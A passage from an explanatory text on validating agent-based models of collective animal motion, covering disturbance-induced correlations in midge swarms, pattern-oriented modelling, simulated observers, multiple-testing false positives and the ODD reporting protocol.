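van der Vaart, Sinhuber and colleagues (2020), in *Environmental Perturbations Induce Correlations in Midge Swarms*, tested the effect of disturbances in a laboratory. In undisturbed swarms, the correlations did not reach even as far as the typical nearest neighbour. The researchers then exposed swarms to pulses of sound, changing light, wind from a fan, and a landmark that moved either suddenly or back and forth. All five disturbances made the correlations reach further, in some cases across a distance comparable to the size of the swarm.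 The wind produced the strongest correlations.

The researchers subtracted the average velocity, which would remove a perfectly uniform wind from the data. The remaining correlations mean that midges near one another moved differently from midges elsewhere in the swarm, either because the wind varied or because they responded to it differently.

van der Vaart and colleagues also simulated midges that respond only to a force pulling them towards the centre of the swarm. Undisturbed, these midges showed no such correlations. When the researchers displaced the whole swarm, correlations appeared across its core as it returned. They conclude that long-range correlations come from disturbances rather than from direct interaction. However, they regard the central force as the net effect of interactions between midges, so the simulation removed interactions between particular individuals without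 removing everything that interaction might do.

### Matching several patterns at once

*Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems* (Grimm, Revilla and colleagues, 2005) develops pattern-oriented modelling from work in ecology. In this approach, a model has to reproduce several patterns, preferably at different scales, because many mechanisms can produce one pattern but fewer can produce all of them. For example, the flock in the wind has a polarisation of 0.93 but almost no correlation after we subtract its average velocity. A model in which neighbours copy one another can easily match the polarisation, but it will usually produce too much correlation.

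*Collective animal motion* (Bonilla and González-Albaladejo, 2026) similarly uses field and laboratory observations of midges as benchmarks for rival models. One benchmark is how long correlations last relative to how far they extend. The duration grows roughly as the distance raised to a power z, and field data give a z of 1.16 or 1.37, depending on the fitting method.

The standard Vicsek model gives a z of 2, which is too high. The inertial spin model, in which agents cannot turn instantly, gives 1.35. A researcher who checked only z would accept the inertial model, but it does worse on two other patterns:

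- **Spacing:** another exponent describes how the reach of the correlations grows as midges get closer to a critical spacing. Its measured value is 0.35, and the model gives 0.75.
- **Decay over time:** after rescaling time, the model's correlations fade in the same way in swarms of every size. In wild swarms, the curves agree only at short times.

Bonilla and González-Albaladejo report better agreement for their own model, a Vicsek swarm held together by a spring-like force, although the model leaves some questions about laboratory swarms open. Because they developed one of the models compared, it would be useful for others to repeat the comparison with patterns chosen in advance. Even a model that matches every pattern could have the wrong mechanism, as with the six circling agents.

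### Simulating the observer

The tests described so far treat the recording as accurate. *The virtual ecologist approach* (Zurell, Berger and colleagues, 2010) describes a way to test the recording and the analysis too. The researcher simulates a system, simulates how an observer would sample it, analyses the samples as if they were real data, and compares the conclusions with what happened in the simulated system.

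In 2008, Wunder and colleagues used this approach to test ways of estimating how a tree's growth rate affects its risk of dying. They simulated a forest in which they knew the true relationship, then sampled it with simulated tree cores and forest surveys. Tree cores gave the most accurate estimates and needed only 60 dead trees. Surveys also worked well, but only with at least 500 trees.

Barra and Ladiana ran a comparable test on methods for detecting interaction. They simulated groups of 10, 30 and 100 agents in which each agent's speed depended on its own past speeds but not on the other agents. An analysis of the group's average speed wrongly indicated an influence between agents in every data set. The average speed of many independent agents depends on its own past as strongly as each agent's speed does, so enlarging the group does not remove the error. A second method, which separates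 the effect of each agent's own past from that of the other agents' past, wrongly detected an influence in only one of 120 data sets.

Correcting for a wind that all agents share takes a further step. Barra and Ladiana remove whatever affects all agents at a given moment and then test whether each agent still follows its near neighbours. The baboons still did, with an influence of 0.233 for the nearest neighbour, 0.140 for the second and zero for the twelfth. This correction also removes any real influence that every agent has equally on every other, and it doesn't remove local causes such as a path that several baboons follow.

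The virtual ecologist approach tests a method only under the conditions included in the simulated world, so a method that passes in a world without wind may still fail in a windy one.

### Does trying many variables create false positives?

Testing many descriptions seems to increase the risk of chance matches, as with Minati's 21 properties. Five variables, four bin widths and three time windows make 60 descriptions, and 60 independent tests at the 5% level would give a 95% chance of at least one false positive. The tests usually overlap, which lowers this figure but does not remove the problem.

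The objection applies to choosing the best of 60 results, but not to requiring a pattern to appear in all 60, since every extra requirement makes it less likely that a pattern passes by chance. However, real patterns with a particular scale, such as the alignment that disappears over 360 ticks, will fail this stricter test.

More data may not help either. Barra and Ladiana calculate how often a common statistical criterion, AIC, selects a model with memory for a series that has none. The error rate is 25% when the candidate models have memories of up to four steps and 29% when there is no limit, however long the series. A stricter criterion, BIC, makes this error less often as the data grow, but in tests on simulated walkers with memory, it identified the correct memory length in only 78% of cases.

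Testing every moment of a recording can produce many false alarms. *Dynamical coupling during collective animal motion* (2013) describes a method that compares a pair of animals with 100 artificial pairs at each time step, using a 5% threshold. Over 1,000 steps, we would expect about 50 false alarms from two animals that ignore each other.

The researcher can divide the significance threshold by the number of tests, which for 60 descriptions means requiring a p-value below 0.0008. This is stricter than necessary when the tests overlap. A better method is to repeat the whole search on shuffled runs, computing all 60 results for each one and keeping the strongest. The researcher then accepts the real run's strongest result only if it beats at least 95% of these. This corrects only for luck. The flock in the wind would still pass, because time-shifting destroys the wind's effect in the shuffled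 runs.

The other remedy is to choose the description before looking at the results. Modellers can record that choice in the ODD ("Overview, Design concepts, Details") protocol, a standard format for describing agent-based models. *ODD Guidance and Checklists* (Grimm, 2020) describes two especially relevant headings. Under "Emergence", modellers state which results arise from the agents' behaviour and which the rules more or less impose. Under "Observation", they state what they measured, when, and how they summarised it, because this "can strongly affect what users understand and believe about the model".

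For the flock in the wind, an accurate "Emergence" entry would list alignment over the ground as imposed by the wind. The "Observation" entry would record that the researcher measured velocity over the ground at every tick. A reader could then ask what the polarisation was relative to the air.

Modellers use ODD widely, and the guide *ODD 2020 Protocol* (September 2025) still treats the 2020 version as the newest. But filling in the headings does not test anything. An author who believed the alignment rule was responsible for the flock's alignment could list that alignment as emergent in good faith. ODD also does not require authors to choose their variables before running the model, so a reader cannot tell from the form alone how many others they tried.

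Fixing everything in advance would also prevent researchers from discovering patterns they had not expected. A practical compromise is to explore one set of runs freely, write down the description and a prediction, and test both on new runs. This is much easier with simulations than with wild midges, because new runs usually take little effort.

Rerunning a simulation with new random numbers exposes patterns that appeared by luck, but not the other mistakes. With bins 90 degrees wide, the flock in the wind will show the same 90-tick cycle in every new run, and its polarisation over the ground will be 0.93 each time. The researcher should also predict what will happen when the conditions change. Someone who attributes the polarisation to the alignment rule would expect the flock to stay aligned in still air, and a single run without the wind would prove them wrong.
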